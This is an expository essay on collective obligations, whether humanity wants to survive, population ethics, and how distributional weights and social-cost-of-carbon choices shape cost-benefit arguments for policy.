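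Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, agrees about obligations but not about abilities. If Hannah plays the piano and Jane the flute, together they can play a duet, even if they have never met. Humanity can likewise make the Earth uninhabitable. Collins gives three reasons to count these as abilities of the group. The result depends on how people's actions fit together, not just on what each could do alone. Different people could bring it about, since if one stops flying, another may start cutting down trees. And the group's ability can explain the result better than a long list of individuals can. Volcanoes and pills don't have abilities in this sense, because their effects don't come from anyone's intentional behaviour.

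But Collins holds that only something that can make decisions can have obligations, because the function of an obligation is to guide decisions. When we demand something of someone or advise them, we leave the decision to them. And she argues that a group can't make decisions without a commitment to a coherent set of views. Even if every person on Earth decided to help halt climate change, there would be billions of decisions, each controlled by the person who made it, and saying "humanity decided" would explain nothing more than saying "each person decided". If a giant loudspeaker in the sky ordered us to halt climate change, nobody could simply decide to do it, because it is beyond any one person's power.

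Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, grants for the sake of argument that humanity is not an agent, but denies that only agents can have obligations. He first argues that people can be able to do something together without forming an agent. Several people may be able to lift a rock that none of them could lift alone. In May 2017, the leaders of Britain's two main parties could together make the general election close, but nobody would conclude that the two rivals were a single agent.

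In Wringe's main case, a boat is sinking near land. If the passengers who can swim jump out, the crew can bring the rest ashore, but no single swimmer's jump is enough. There is no time to organise. If none of the swimmers jumps and the others drown, the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying, "We could not have saved them." Wringe thinks an attractive explanation is that the swimmers had a collective obligation, which gave each of them a duty to jump.

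Lawford-Smith's conditional duties do not easily explain this case. Suppose that each swimmer ought to jump if the others will, and each correctly expects the others to stay. Nobody breaks a conditional duty, yet the swimmers let people drown whom they could easily have saved. She could add that each swimmer had a duty to call out, or to show willingness by moving to the side, and often this would identify who did wrong. Wringe's explanation is better if there was no time even for that. But humanity's problems usually leave time to organise, and in those cases duties to organise can explain much of what he explains by the collective obligation.

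In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe answers the point about decisions. He accepts that an obligation must be addressed to someone who can deliberate, but denies that the addressee must be the one who has the obligation. If young children have to be quiet at the theatre, we address their parents, whose task is to quieten them. In the same way, we can address an unorganised group's obligation to its members. Wringe suggests that in 1945 the German people might have had an obligation to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice, although no German could do this alone and there was no German state to do it. Individual Germans would then have had a duty to help set up a state with just courts. They didn't already need to be a collective agent, because individuals can create one by their own acts.

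| | Can a group that is not an agent have abilities? | Must whatever has an obligation be able to decide for itself? | Can humanity have obligations now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawford-Smith | No | Yes, because only agents can act | No |
| Collins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wringe | Yes | No, if its members can decide | Yes |

Lawford-Smith therefore disagrees with Collins and Wringe about whether unorganised people can do something together. Collins is more persuasive on this point, because we need some way to say that the swimmers could have saved the boat. Collins thinks that only something able to make decisions can have an obligation, and Wringe disagrees. For Collins, an order to halt climate change guides nobody until we turn it into tasks for particular people. Wringe agrees that individuals need their own tasks, but thinks that the collective obligation explains why they have them. In practice,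 both would tell people to organise.

Neither position requires humanity to want anything. The swimmers might have an obligation to leave the boat even if they would all rather stay dry. If Wringe is right, humanity could have an obligation to reduce the risk of its extinction, but we would still need separate evidence that it wants to survive.

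## Whether a civilisation wants to persist

Someone who says that humanity wants to survive might mean that most people want it to, which surveys can check. They might mean that people's preferences add up in favour of survival, but adding them up also requires measuring their strength on a common scale and deciding whose to include. They might mean that humanity is an organised group with survival as its aim, which requires a body that can adopt one. Or they might mean only that humanity behaves as if it had that aim, which depends on what it does when something threatens it. On any of these readings, the claim is unclear until we know what is supposed to survive.

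### Agreement in words

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant argues against the idea that everyone's desire for happiness could supply a law for everyone. Each person wants his own happiness, so the shared desire can lead to conflict as easily as to harmony. As an example, Kant repeats a story about King Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. Francis supposedly said that he wanted whatever his "brother Charles" wanted.

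"I want my people to survive" works the same way. The aim is agent-relative, because "my people" refers to a different group for each speaker. Two peoples on separate islands can both have what they want. But suppose a catastrophe is coming and the only shelter has room for one of them. Each people values its own survival at 1, the survival of the other people alone at *v*, and the extinction of both at 0. They can toss a coin for the shelter or fight over it, but a fight has a one in five chance of destroying it. If the shelter survives, the stronger people has an 80 per cent chance of winning it. For the stronger people, fighting is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) and the coin toss is worth 0.5 + 0.5*v*, so it prefers to fight if *v* is below about 0.41. Its members can truthfully say that they want humanity to survive, since they would rather the other people survived than nobody. Yet they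 would accept a one in five chance of extinction to improve their own prospects.

People may also want themselves, their descendants, their culture or their species to continue. The table shows how some of these wishes could be fulfilled without others for Ana, who has a daughter and speaks a language few others know.

| What happens | Ana lives out her life | Her descendants continue | Her culture continues | Humans continue |
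|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can have any more children | Yes | No | No | No |
| Her people adopt another language and way of life | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A plague kills her family but spares her neighbours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humans slowly evolve into a new species that keeps her people's customs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers disagree about whether the last case is a loss. In the Daily Nous discussion *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished it from "terminal extinction", in which the population falls permanently to zero and leaves no successors. *Extinction of the human species* gives a common definition of existential risk that refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the new species. Someone who works to reduce existential risk may therefore be content with an outcome that someone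 attached to *Homo sapiens* would regret.

### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 of them (78 per cent) said it would. To find out why, they adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first difference (between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying) or the second (between 80 per cent and everyone dying) was greater. A person who only counts deaths should choose the first. Schubert and colleagues said that people who chose the second found extinction "uniquely bad".

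Different groups received different versions of the question. The table shows what share of the people who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
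| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, utopian future | 77% | 67% |

The two British figures most often quoted are 50 out of 213 people (23 per cent) and 165 out of 215 (77 per cent). Including the people who ranked the outcomes in some other way lowers these to 19 and 67 per cent. The American result for sterility did not differ significantly from the result for the basic question.

On the basic question, most people object to extinction mainly because it kills people. They want the individuals now alive to go on living, which is not the same as wanting humanity to continue. Schubert and colleagues think that people neglect the long term until something draws their attention to it, and the effect of the reminder supports this. The utopian version also changes what people are judging, because it promises a future without war, crime or depression, whereas the 183 people in the American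 survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present. People may not agree on what a utopia would be like, either. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who didn't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in total, recruited online between 2022 and 2024. In two American samples and a Chinese one, between 66 and 70 per cent said extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. If thinking extinction would be bad counts as wanting humanity to survive, most people in these samples wanted it to survive the century. Adding up their preferences would probably give the same result. In the first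 American sample, 68.6 per cent called extinction bad and 6.5 per cent called it good, so the second group would have to care more than ten times as much per person, on a common scale, to reverse it.

But this compares survival with extinction as if survival required no sacrifices. When Coleman and colleagues asked one American sample whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. When they asked another sample to rank eight priorities, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Sixth place isn't a typical opinion, because many people must have ranked extinction close to the top or the bottom. The ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, and it would have been only 2.29 if equal numbers had chosen each of the eight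 places.

People's priorities were also hard to shift. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't raise its priority either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, and acknowledge that they didn't closely study how much people prioritise the needs of those now alive.

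A newer poll shows a similar gap between voters' fear of AI and the priority they give it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can dread extinction and still think that two other problems are more urgent.

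Religion complicates the answers. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues of 1,409 adults, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to view the end more positively than other groups did, as a step towards something better. As Torres points out, most world religions hold that people have immortal souls, so many believers think humanity will survive the end of the world. Viewing that end positively therefore doesn't mean welcoming extinction.

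All these figures come from a few countries, and most come from people who sign up to answer questionnaires online. ORI's *The End of the World* describes an American project, due to run until 2028, that will ask nationally representative samples about extinction.

Some people seem to value humanity's continuation apart from the lives it would contain. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a humanity of one million people at a time for 300,000 years to one of a billion at a time for 300 years. Participants knew that the total number of people and their happiness would be the same, so a wish for more happy lives can't explain the choice. The abstract doesn't give the sample size or the size of the majority. In an unpublished survey described in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex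 Ethics*, 69 per cent of 198 Britons preferred a population of two million people who live for 100 years to one of 64 million who live for 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life. That survey was about individual lifespans, not how long humanity lasts, but it also suggests that many people don't judge futures by their totals.

### Needing people to come after us

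The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that humanity's survival matters to us more than we realise. He asks you to imagine that you will live a full life but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. Much of what you do now would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher whose work might take decades to produce a treatment would have few or no patients to help.

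Some of your distress would be for people you love who would die early. To rule out this cause, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but he expects people would still lose interest in much of what they do, and the reason must be that nobody will come after them. Yet we all know we will die, and this doesn't usually make our work seem pointless. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

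This is a prediction about how people would react, and some of his commentators doubted it. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that friendship, music and relief from pain would still be worth having in a world without a future. Coleman and colleagues planned to test the closely related idea that people prefer humanity to last a long time because it gives their own lives more meaning.

If Scheffler is right, nearly everyone has a reason to want successors, whatever they say in a survey. But people need successors for different purposes. The cancer researcher needs patients, a poet may need readers of her language, and a priest may need people who keep his faith. Successors who had forgotten the language and abandoned the faith would be enough for the researcher but not for the other two. Most of these projects need humanity to last only for centuries, not millions of years. Scheffler discusses a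 scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because such a distant end doesn't seem like a reason to stop.

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Someone who never exists therefore avoids all the pains of life and misses nothing. On this view, bringing a person into existence always harms that person, and the sooner people stop having children the better. Benatar doesn't recommend killing anyone, because he thinks death is bad for people who already exist. He accepts that the last generation would have a hard time.

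Critics ask why a missing pleasure isn't bad if a missing pain can be good even when nobody exists to benefit from it. Benatar replies that the asymmetry explains other beliefs we hold, such as that we have a duty not to create people who would be miserable but no duty to create people who would be happy.

In a 2021 essay in the *New Statesman*, Roger Crisp argued more cautiously that extinction might be good, and that we should think harder about whether it would be. Some people would refuse to go through a period of terrible agony however much pleasure they were offered in return. If no amount of pleasure can make up for such agony, a future that contains enough of it might be worse than no future at all.

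Benatar and Crisp discuss whether survival is good, not whether people want it. Benatar can accept every survey result above and reply that most people want something bad. Even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that people lack the wish to survive.

### Counting the dead and the unborn

Surveys reach only the living, but Ord's view of humanity also includes the dead and the unborn. The dead outnumber the living by about twelve to one, so if their wishes had equal weight they could outvote us on everything. We know that some of them wanted their family or city to last, but most left no record of their wishes. Fulfilling such wishes may benefit the dead if well-being consists in having one's desires met, but not if it consists in happiness.

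The number of future people, unlike the number of dead people, depends on what we decide. Suppose a colony of ten people has to decide whether to have children, and six would rather let the colony end. If it ends, the majority for ending it remains six to four. If it continues, say a hundred more people live there and 95 of them are glad it did. The majority is then 99 to 11 for continuing. Whichever decision the colony makes, most of the people who ever live there support it. We can't use the wishes of everyone who ever lives there to guide the decision, because we don't know who they are until we have made it.

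Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, avoid this problem by leaving the judgement to a planner who considers only people not yet conceived. She compares population profiles, which list how many people would be in each "position", such as living in comfort or going hungry. Her rankings must meet three conditions. She must be able to rank all profiles consistently. Adding the same people to two profiles must not change which one she prefers. And no improvement can be infinitely more important than another, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when she can assign a number to each position and rank profiles by the total across people.

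Suppose she gives comfort a value of 5 and hunger a value of 2. Ten billion comfortable people then have a total of 50 billion, which is better than the total of 40 billion for twenty billion hungry people. If she adds 2 to both values, the totals become 70 and 80 billion, and the hungry population ranks higher. The zero point made no difference in the settlement, where the same three people would exist whatever they chose, but here it can reverse the ranking. A future without people has a total of zero, so the planner prefers survival only when the people who would exist have a positive total.

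Rusonik and Gilboa interpret a value of zero to mean that the planner thinks a person in that position would be indifferent between existing and not existing. She decides this without asking the people concerned, so her ranking doesn't show that future people want to exist. The ranking needn't favour survival either. A planner who agreed with Benatar could give every position a negative number, meet all three conditions and rank an empty future above every populated one. Rusonik and Gilboa don't offer their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and they expect many people to find adding up reasonable in some settings but not in others.

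A preference for a long-lasting humanity may violate the condition that adding the same people to two profiles doesn't change which one is preferred. Suppose a planner wants somebody to be alive in every century. If there are a million people this century and nobody in the next, she would rather add one person to the next century than to this one. If there are also a million people in the next century, she no longer has any reason to prefer one addition to the other, but the condition requires her to keep her preference. She could treat "being the only person alive that century" as a separate position, but then the profiles would include impossible ones, such as one with two people in that position in the same century. Rusonik and Gilboa recognise a similar problem with positions that describe how a person compares with others.

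### Survival without a wish to survive

Humanity has no procedure for adopting survival as an aim, so Maheshwari suggests asking how it might become a group agent, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's *The Precipice*. Smaller groups do have aims that could help humanity survive. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, to test a way of preventing impacts. But that aim belonged to NASA and its partners, not humanity as a whole, and protecting the Earth from asteroids is only a small part of keeping humanity alive.

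Ord compares humanity to a young person, who has a future to grow into even without plans. This might seem to give humanity a goal without a procedure for choosing one. Maheshwari describes an objection by the philosopher James Lenman, that whether humanity is young depends on how long it lasts. If it lasts another million years, we are living in its childhood, and if it ends tomorrow, we are living in its old age. She suggests that Ord could reply that humanity does have a goal, to fulfil its potential. But then we need to know what would count as fulfilling it and how we could tell we hadn't already done so.

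That leaves the claim that humanity behaves as if it wanted to survive. We might say a thermostat "wants" a room to be at 20 degrees because it turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Similarly, it would be evidence for the claim if a civilisation changes its behaviour when something threatens its survival. Survival alone is much weaker evidence, because civilisations that died out aren't here for us to count.

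Suppose 1,000 peoples have no views about their own survival. Half live on remote islands, with a 5 per cent chance of dying out each century, and half live on a dangerous plain, where the chance is 20 per cent. After twenty centuries, we would expect about 179 island peoples and about six plains peoples to remain. Nearly all the survivors would be islanders, because the sea protected them. A visitor might wrongly conclude that they had chosen isolation in order to last. We can infer that surviving peoples probably have something that helps them survive, but it need not be a wish to survive.

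A population can also grow or shrink for reasons other than a wish to grow or disappear. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. At that rate, each generation is about a third as large as the one before. Couples had small families because of housing costs, long working hours and their own preferences, and few were trying to reduce the country's population. Similarly, the world's population grew from about one billion in 1800 to eight billion in 2022 because of falling death rates and the choices of families who were not trying to enlarge the species.

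Competition can also lead to a future that hardly anyone wants. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". One of his examples is the rise of agriculture. Many early farmers probably worked harder and ate worse than hunter-gatherers. But farming could feed more people on the same land, so farming groups grew and displaced others without anyone having to choose a farming world. Assadi thinks humanity could avoid such a future through a world government, strong cooperation among states, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Without any of these, groups that give up a competitive advantage for something they value may lose out to groups that don't.

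A failure to prevent extinction also doesn't show that people are indifferent to it. Suppose each of a hundred countries can pay 1 to reduce the risk, and each payment is worth 0.05 to every country. If they all pay, each gains 5 for a cost of 1. But each country gains only 0.05 from its own payment, so it does better by letting the others pay. If every country reasons this way, none of them pays, even though they would all prefer that everyone did.

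The risk of extinction can also discourage spending on the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) studies how people's impatience depends on both their own mortality and the danger of human extinction, and argues that acknowledging the danger reduces the incentive to prevent it. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, a benefit a century away has about a 37 per cent chance of reaching anyone. At 2 per cent a year, the chance is about 13 per cent. So people may spend less on the future because they expect extinction, even if they badly want humanity to survive.

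People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence sometimes say that every civilisation wants to expand. In a 1975 article, the astronomer Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed in our galaxy, some of them would probably have reached the Earth by now. He rejected the reply that other civilisations might not be interested in travelling, because this would have to be true of every civilisation at every time. Jason Wright and colleagues later called the assumption that all members of a civilisation have the same motives the "monocultural fallacy".

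They were criticising explanations of why nobody has visited us, but the criticism also applies to the claim that civilisations want to expand. Suppose a civilisation contains a thousand independent groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of sending out settlers in a given century. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99.99 per cent, although 99 per cent of the groups can be expected to stay at home. If the settlers' descendants are also more likely to settle new places, most of the inhabited planets may eventually belong to them. Hart's argument therefore needs only a few groups that want to expand and nobody able to stop them, not a civilisation that wants to expand. Those groups may not care whether their civilisation lasts, and some may have left to get away from it.

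## How "we" and "maximising utility" are used to argue for policies

A minister who says that a policy maximises utility, or that "we" must adopt it, has decided whose gains and losses count, what to measure, how much weight each person gets and who may speak for the group. Someone who agrees with her about all the policy's effects may still reject it because they would make one of these decisions differently.

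### Winners who could pay

When economists call a policy efficient, they often mean that it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's main example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Bread became cheaper and landlords lost income, but the government could have taxed the winners to make up the landlords' losses. Kaldor considered whether it should do so a political question on which economists had no special authority. He thought this answered Robbins's objection.

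Suppose a lawyer with an income of $100,000 gains $1,000 from a policy, and a cleaner with an income of $20,000 loses $600. The lawyer could pay the cleaner $700, which would leave the lawyer $300 better off and the cleaner $100 better off. The Pareto principle is enough to approve the policy and the payment together, but without the payment the cleaner is $600 poorer.

Hicks defended the test even when the winners don't compensate the losers. He thought that if a country applied it to every decision, people would gain from some and lose from others, and after long enough almost everyone would probably be better off. This works if the losses are spread around, but a money test tends to favour people with money, because they can offer more for what they want. If a planner puts each new road where the residents would pay least to avoid the noise, the same poor districts may get the road every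 time.

Another problem, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941, is that a policy and its repeal can both pass the test. Suppose Ana has two loads of firewood and Ben has one sack of flour. Both would rather have one load and one sack than two of either. A reform leaves Ana with one load and Ben with two sacks. Ben has gained, and he could give Ana a sack. She would then have a load and a sack, which she prefers to two loads, and he would still have as much flour as he started with. If he kept back a little of the flour he gave her, both would be better off than before the reform, so the reform passes.

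Now suppose someone proposes to reverse the reform. Ana would gain a load of firewood and Ben would lose a sack. Ana could then give Ben a load, leaving her with one load, as under the reform, and him with one of each instead of two sacks. If she gave him slightly less than a full load, both would be better off than under the reform, so the reversal passes the test too.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. By that rule, neither change in the example is an improvement. William Gorman showed in 1955 that even this stricter test can rank three or more options in a circle. A change and its reversal can't both pass in the case of the lawyer and the cleaner, where only money changes hands and prices stay the same, because one total can't be both higher and lower than another. Both can pass when a policy changes which goods exist as well as who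 has them.

### What a dollar is worth

The unweighted total for the lawyer and the cleaner is +$400. If we weight each person's dollars in inverse proportion to income, the cleaner's count five times as much as the lawyer's, and the total is $1,000 − 5 × $600 = −$2,000. Weighting this way amounts to comparing the changes as shares of income, with the lawyer gaining 1 per cent and the cleaner losing 3 per cent.

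The total of −$2,000 is in dollars as the lawyer values them. In dollars as the cleaner values them, the lawyer's gain is worth $200 and the total is −$400. The choice of unit changes the size of the total but not its sign, which depends on how quickly we think the value of a dollar falls as income rises. The table assumes that the weight is income raised to a negative power, and shows the effect of the exponents that governments have used. It treats each person as typical of an income group.

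| Exponent | Weight on the cleaner's dollar (lawyer's = 1) | Total | Source of the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +$400 | US guidance of 2003 (no weights) |
| 1 | 5 | −$2,000 | Weights inverse to income |
| 1.3 | 8.1 | −$3,862 | UK guidance of 2026 |
| 1.4 | 9.5 | −$4,711 | US guidance of 2023 |

The policy fails at any exponent above about 0.32, so people who disagree about the right number may still agree about the policy.

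The American guidance comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that tells federal agencies how to analyse proposed regulations. In the 2003 version of its Circular A-4, OMB asked agencies to add up benefits and costs in unweighted dollars and to describe separately who gains and who loses. The revised version, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), also let agencies multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight. To calculate the weight, agencies divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.4.

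The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order issued in January, instructed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB did so in February. American agencies therefore again use unweighted totals for regulations. Circular A-94, a companion document on government spending, received the same weights in 2023, and OMB left it in place when it withdrew the revised A-4. Circular A-94 is the main subject of Liscow and Sunstein's *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, whose title refers to the distinction between a larger total of dollars and a larger total of well-being.

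British officials do use weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current guidance for public spending, tells them to calculate a group's weight from incomes adjusted for household size, by dividing the national median by the group's median and raising the result to the power 1.3. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted figures. The housing ministry, MHCLG, tells its analysts to make the size of any weights clear to decision makers.

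Weights make the largest difference to transfers. OMB defines a transfer as a gain for one group and a loss of equal dollar value for another, and lets agencies either count both sides or leave both out. Without weights, the two sides cancel, so moving $1,000 from the lawyer to the cleaner adds nothing to the total. With weights of 1 and 5, it adds $4,000. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) reports an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the analysis the White House requires gives no useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules. We should expect this of an unweighted total, since benefit payments are often meant to move money to people who need it more.

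The main objection to weights is that taxes are a better way to help the poor. Suppose a safety rule costs the lawyer $1,000 and benefits the cleaner by $250. With a weight of 1 for the lawyer and 5 for the cleaner, the rule passes with a weighted total of +$250. But if the government taxed the lawyer $1,000 and lost a fifth of it in the transfer, the cleaner would get $800. The objection is a good one if the tax is a real alternative. But an agency that regulates ladders can't raise taxes, and if the legislature won't either, the cleaner gets either $250 from the rule or nothing.

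To use weights, officials also need to know who will gain and lose. OMB notes that a cost to a company ultimately falls on its customers, workers or owners, who may have very different incomes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) discusses the modelling and data problems this creates. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies can still do it, and that weights correct a bias against people on low incomes.

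Before applying any weights, analysts have to decide how to measure benefits that have no market price. To value preventing a death, American agencies look at what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $13 million in total to prevent an average of one death. Rich people pay more for safety than poor people, but agencies use the same figure for everyone. So a rule that removes this risk at a cost of $1,000 per person passes, with a benefit of $13 million against a cost of $10 million. If the people affected are poor and would pay only $300 each, the benefit measured by their own choices is $3 million, and the rule would fail.

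A single figure treats everybody's life as equally valuable. It can also make poor people pay for safety they would rather not buy, if the cost falls on them. If somebody else pays, that complaint disappears. Here the choice of measure does the work of a weight, even though the analysis officially has none. (The tax reforms of Caradonna and Raines also changed places when the unit changed from money to a proportion of consumption.)

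An analyst can also change a total by leaving something out. Farber argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that American agencies now overlook key benefits of the regulations they are repealing. If a repeal saves companies $5 million and exposes people to $8 million worth of illness, it fails a cost-benefit test, but it passes if nobody puts a figure on the illness.

### Whose harm a tonne of carbon does

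The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts estimate the damage in each future year and discount it, which means giving less weight to later damage. US administrations have disagreed about whose damage to include. The table gives official estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2018 or 2020 dollars.

| Estimate | Whose harm | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
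|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Worldwide | 3% | 50 |
| First Trump administration | United States only | 3% | 7 |
| First Trump administration | United States only | 7% | 1 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 5% | 14 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | 51 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | 76 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | 120 |
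| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | 190 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, leaving out people abroad reduces the figure from $50 to $7. Raising the rate to 7 per cent reduces it to $1. The rate has a large effect because most of the damage is far in the future. At 2 per cent, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $52, and at 7 per cent as little more than $1. Newer models of the climate and its effects raised the estimate from $76 to $120 at the same rate, and a lower rate raised it to $190.

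A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $20 a tonne is worth adopting if we count harm worldwide, discounted at 3 per cent, but not if we count only harm to Americans. An American who cares only about Americans may still have reason to support it. In its 2023 Circular, OMB told agencies to focus on citizens and residents in many circumstances, but it also gave reasons unrelated to concern for foreigners for sometimes using a global figure. One is that other countries may cut emissions too if the US does. If each tonne cut is worth $7 to Americans, the rule pays for itself if each tonne Americans cut leads other countries to cut at least another 1.9 tonnes.

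OMB also doubted the domestic figure. In 2021 it had concluded that the available models gave an "unreasonably incomplete underestimate" of the harm to Americans, who may also suffer from damage to trading partners or from conflict abroad. Some of the gap between $7 and $50 may therefore reflect measurement error rather than disagreement about who matters. OMB added that an agency that counts benefits to foreigners should generally count costs to them too, so one that includes the Bangladeshi farmers a rule protects would also include the foreign steelworkers it puts out of work.

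Anyone who counts people abroad must still decide how much weight to give them. If a family with an income of $2,000 a year loses $100 in a flood, an unweighted global total treats this like a $100 loss to the lawyer, although the family has lost 5 per cent of its income and the lawyer would lose 0.1 per cent.

Discounting contains a weight of the same kind, because one reason to discount is that future people will probably be richer. The Treasury's two exponents are hard to reconcile. It uses 1.3 for people alive today, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting uses 1.0. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about 7.2 times as rich as people today, and the discounting exponent gives a pound of theirs a weight of 0.14. The other exponent gives a weight of 0.08 to a pound belonging to someone alive today who is 7.2 times as rich as the typical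 person. There may be a reason to treat these two people differently, but it can't be their wealth, because they are equally rich.

Current American policy goes further than leaving out harm to foreigners. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of officials who produced the estimates and withdrew its work. In May, OMB told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it, and expected such cases to be few or none. An agency that follows this instruction counts the harm from a tonne of emissions as zero in its money total, including the harm to Americans.

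*The Green Book* defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. But since 2009 the British government has based its carbon values on the cost of meeting emissions targets, not on estimates of the damage emissions cause. This lets officials put a high price on carbon without deciding how much harm abroad matters, since Parliament and the governments that negotiated the targets have already made much of that decision.

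### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the energy of distant stars as part of "our great common endowment", which is draining away unused. He supposes that our region of the universe contains ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. If each person lives for a century, each second of delay in settling these stars loses tens of trillions of possible lives.

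Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, although his argument seems to favour haste. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of what they offer, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

Bostrom presents the argument as a consequence of utilitarianism, and it doesn't depend on humanity wanting anything. It does depend on counting people who will exist only if the settlement goes ahead. He also considers a utilitarian who counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. This utilitarian has much more reason to hurry. Suppose a technology that would give everybody alive a vastly longer life is almost ready, and that further testing would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion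 people alive, testing saves 80 million of them on average, but about 60 million people die during each year of delay. If we count only people now alive, the testing is worth a delay of about sixteen months, instead of ten million years.

The weight we give to possible people matters much less than whether we count them at all. The stars in Bostrom's argument could support 10²³ people at a time. If each of them counts for only a billionth as much as a living person, they still outweigh the eight billion people now alive by more than ten thousand to one. But if the average life around those stars would be worse than no life, the same calculation implies that settling there would be a catastrophe.

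The New York Review of Books raises a related worry about Ord's *The Precipice*, that counting the future in full would make us "moral slaves" to it. Suppose every century of civilisation has the same value and carries a one in six chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect to last six centuries. If people alive today could permanently halve the risk, humanity could expect to last twelve, so halving the risk is worth six centuries. Halving it again is worth another twelve. People who have already made sacrifices for a safer future ought therefore to make even larger ones next.

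This calculation depends on the reduction being permanent. If we can halve the risk only for the present century, and it then returns to one in six, the expected gain is half a century. That's still a lot, but it is a twelfth of what a permanent reduction would achieve, and each later generation would have to reduce its own risk. The review also raises the question of why the living should make sacrifices for people who won't exist without those sacrifices.

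Ord proposes that humanity should first reach safety, then reflect at length on what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve it. The second stage is a sensible response to the problem of who may speak for everyone, because it leaves the choice of goal to a long discussion among many people. But during the first stage, before that discussion, somebody has to decide which technologies to restrict and who will be made worse off. If a government limits the sale of custom-made DNA to prevent engineered pandemics, nearly everyone becomes a little safer, while some patients wait longer for a treatment.

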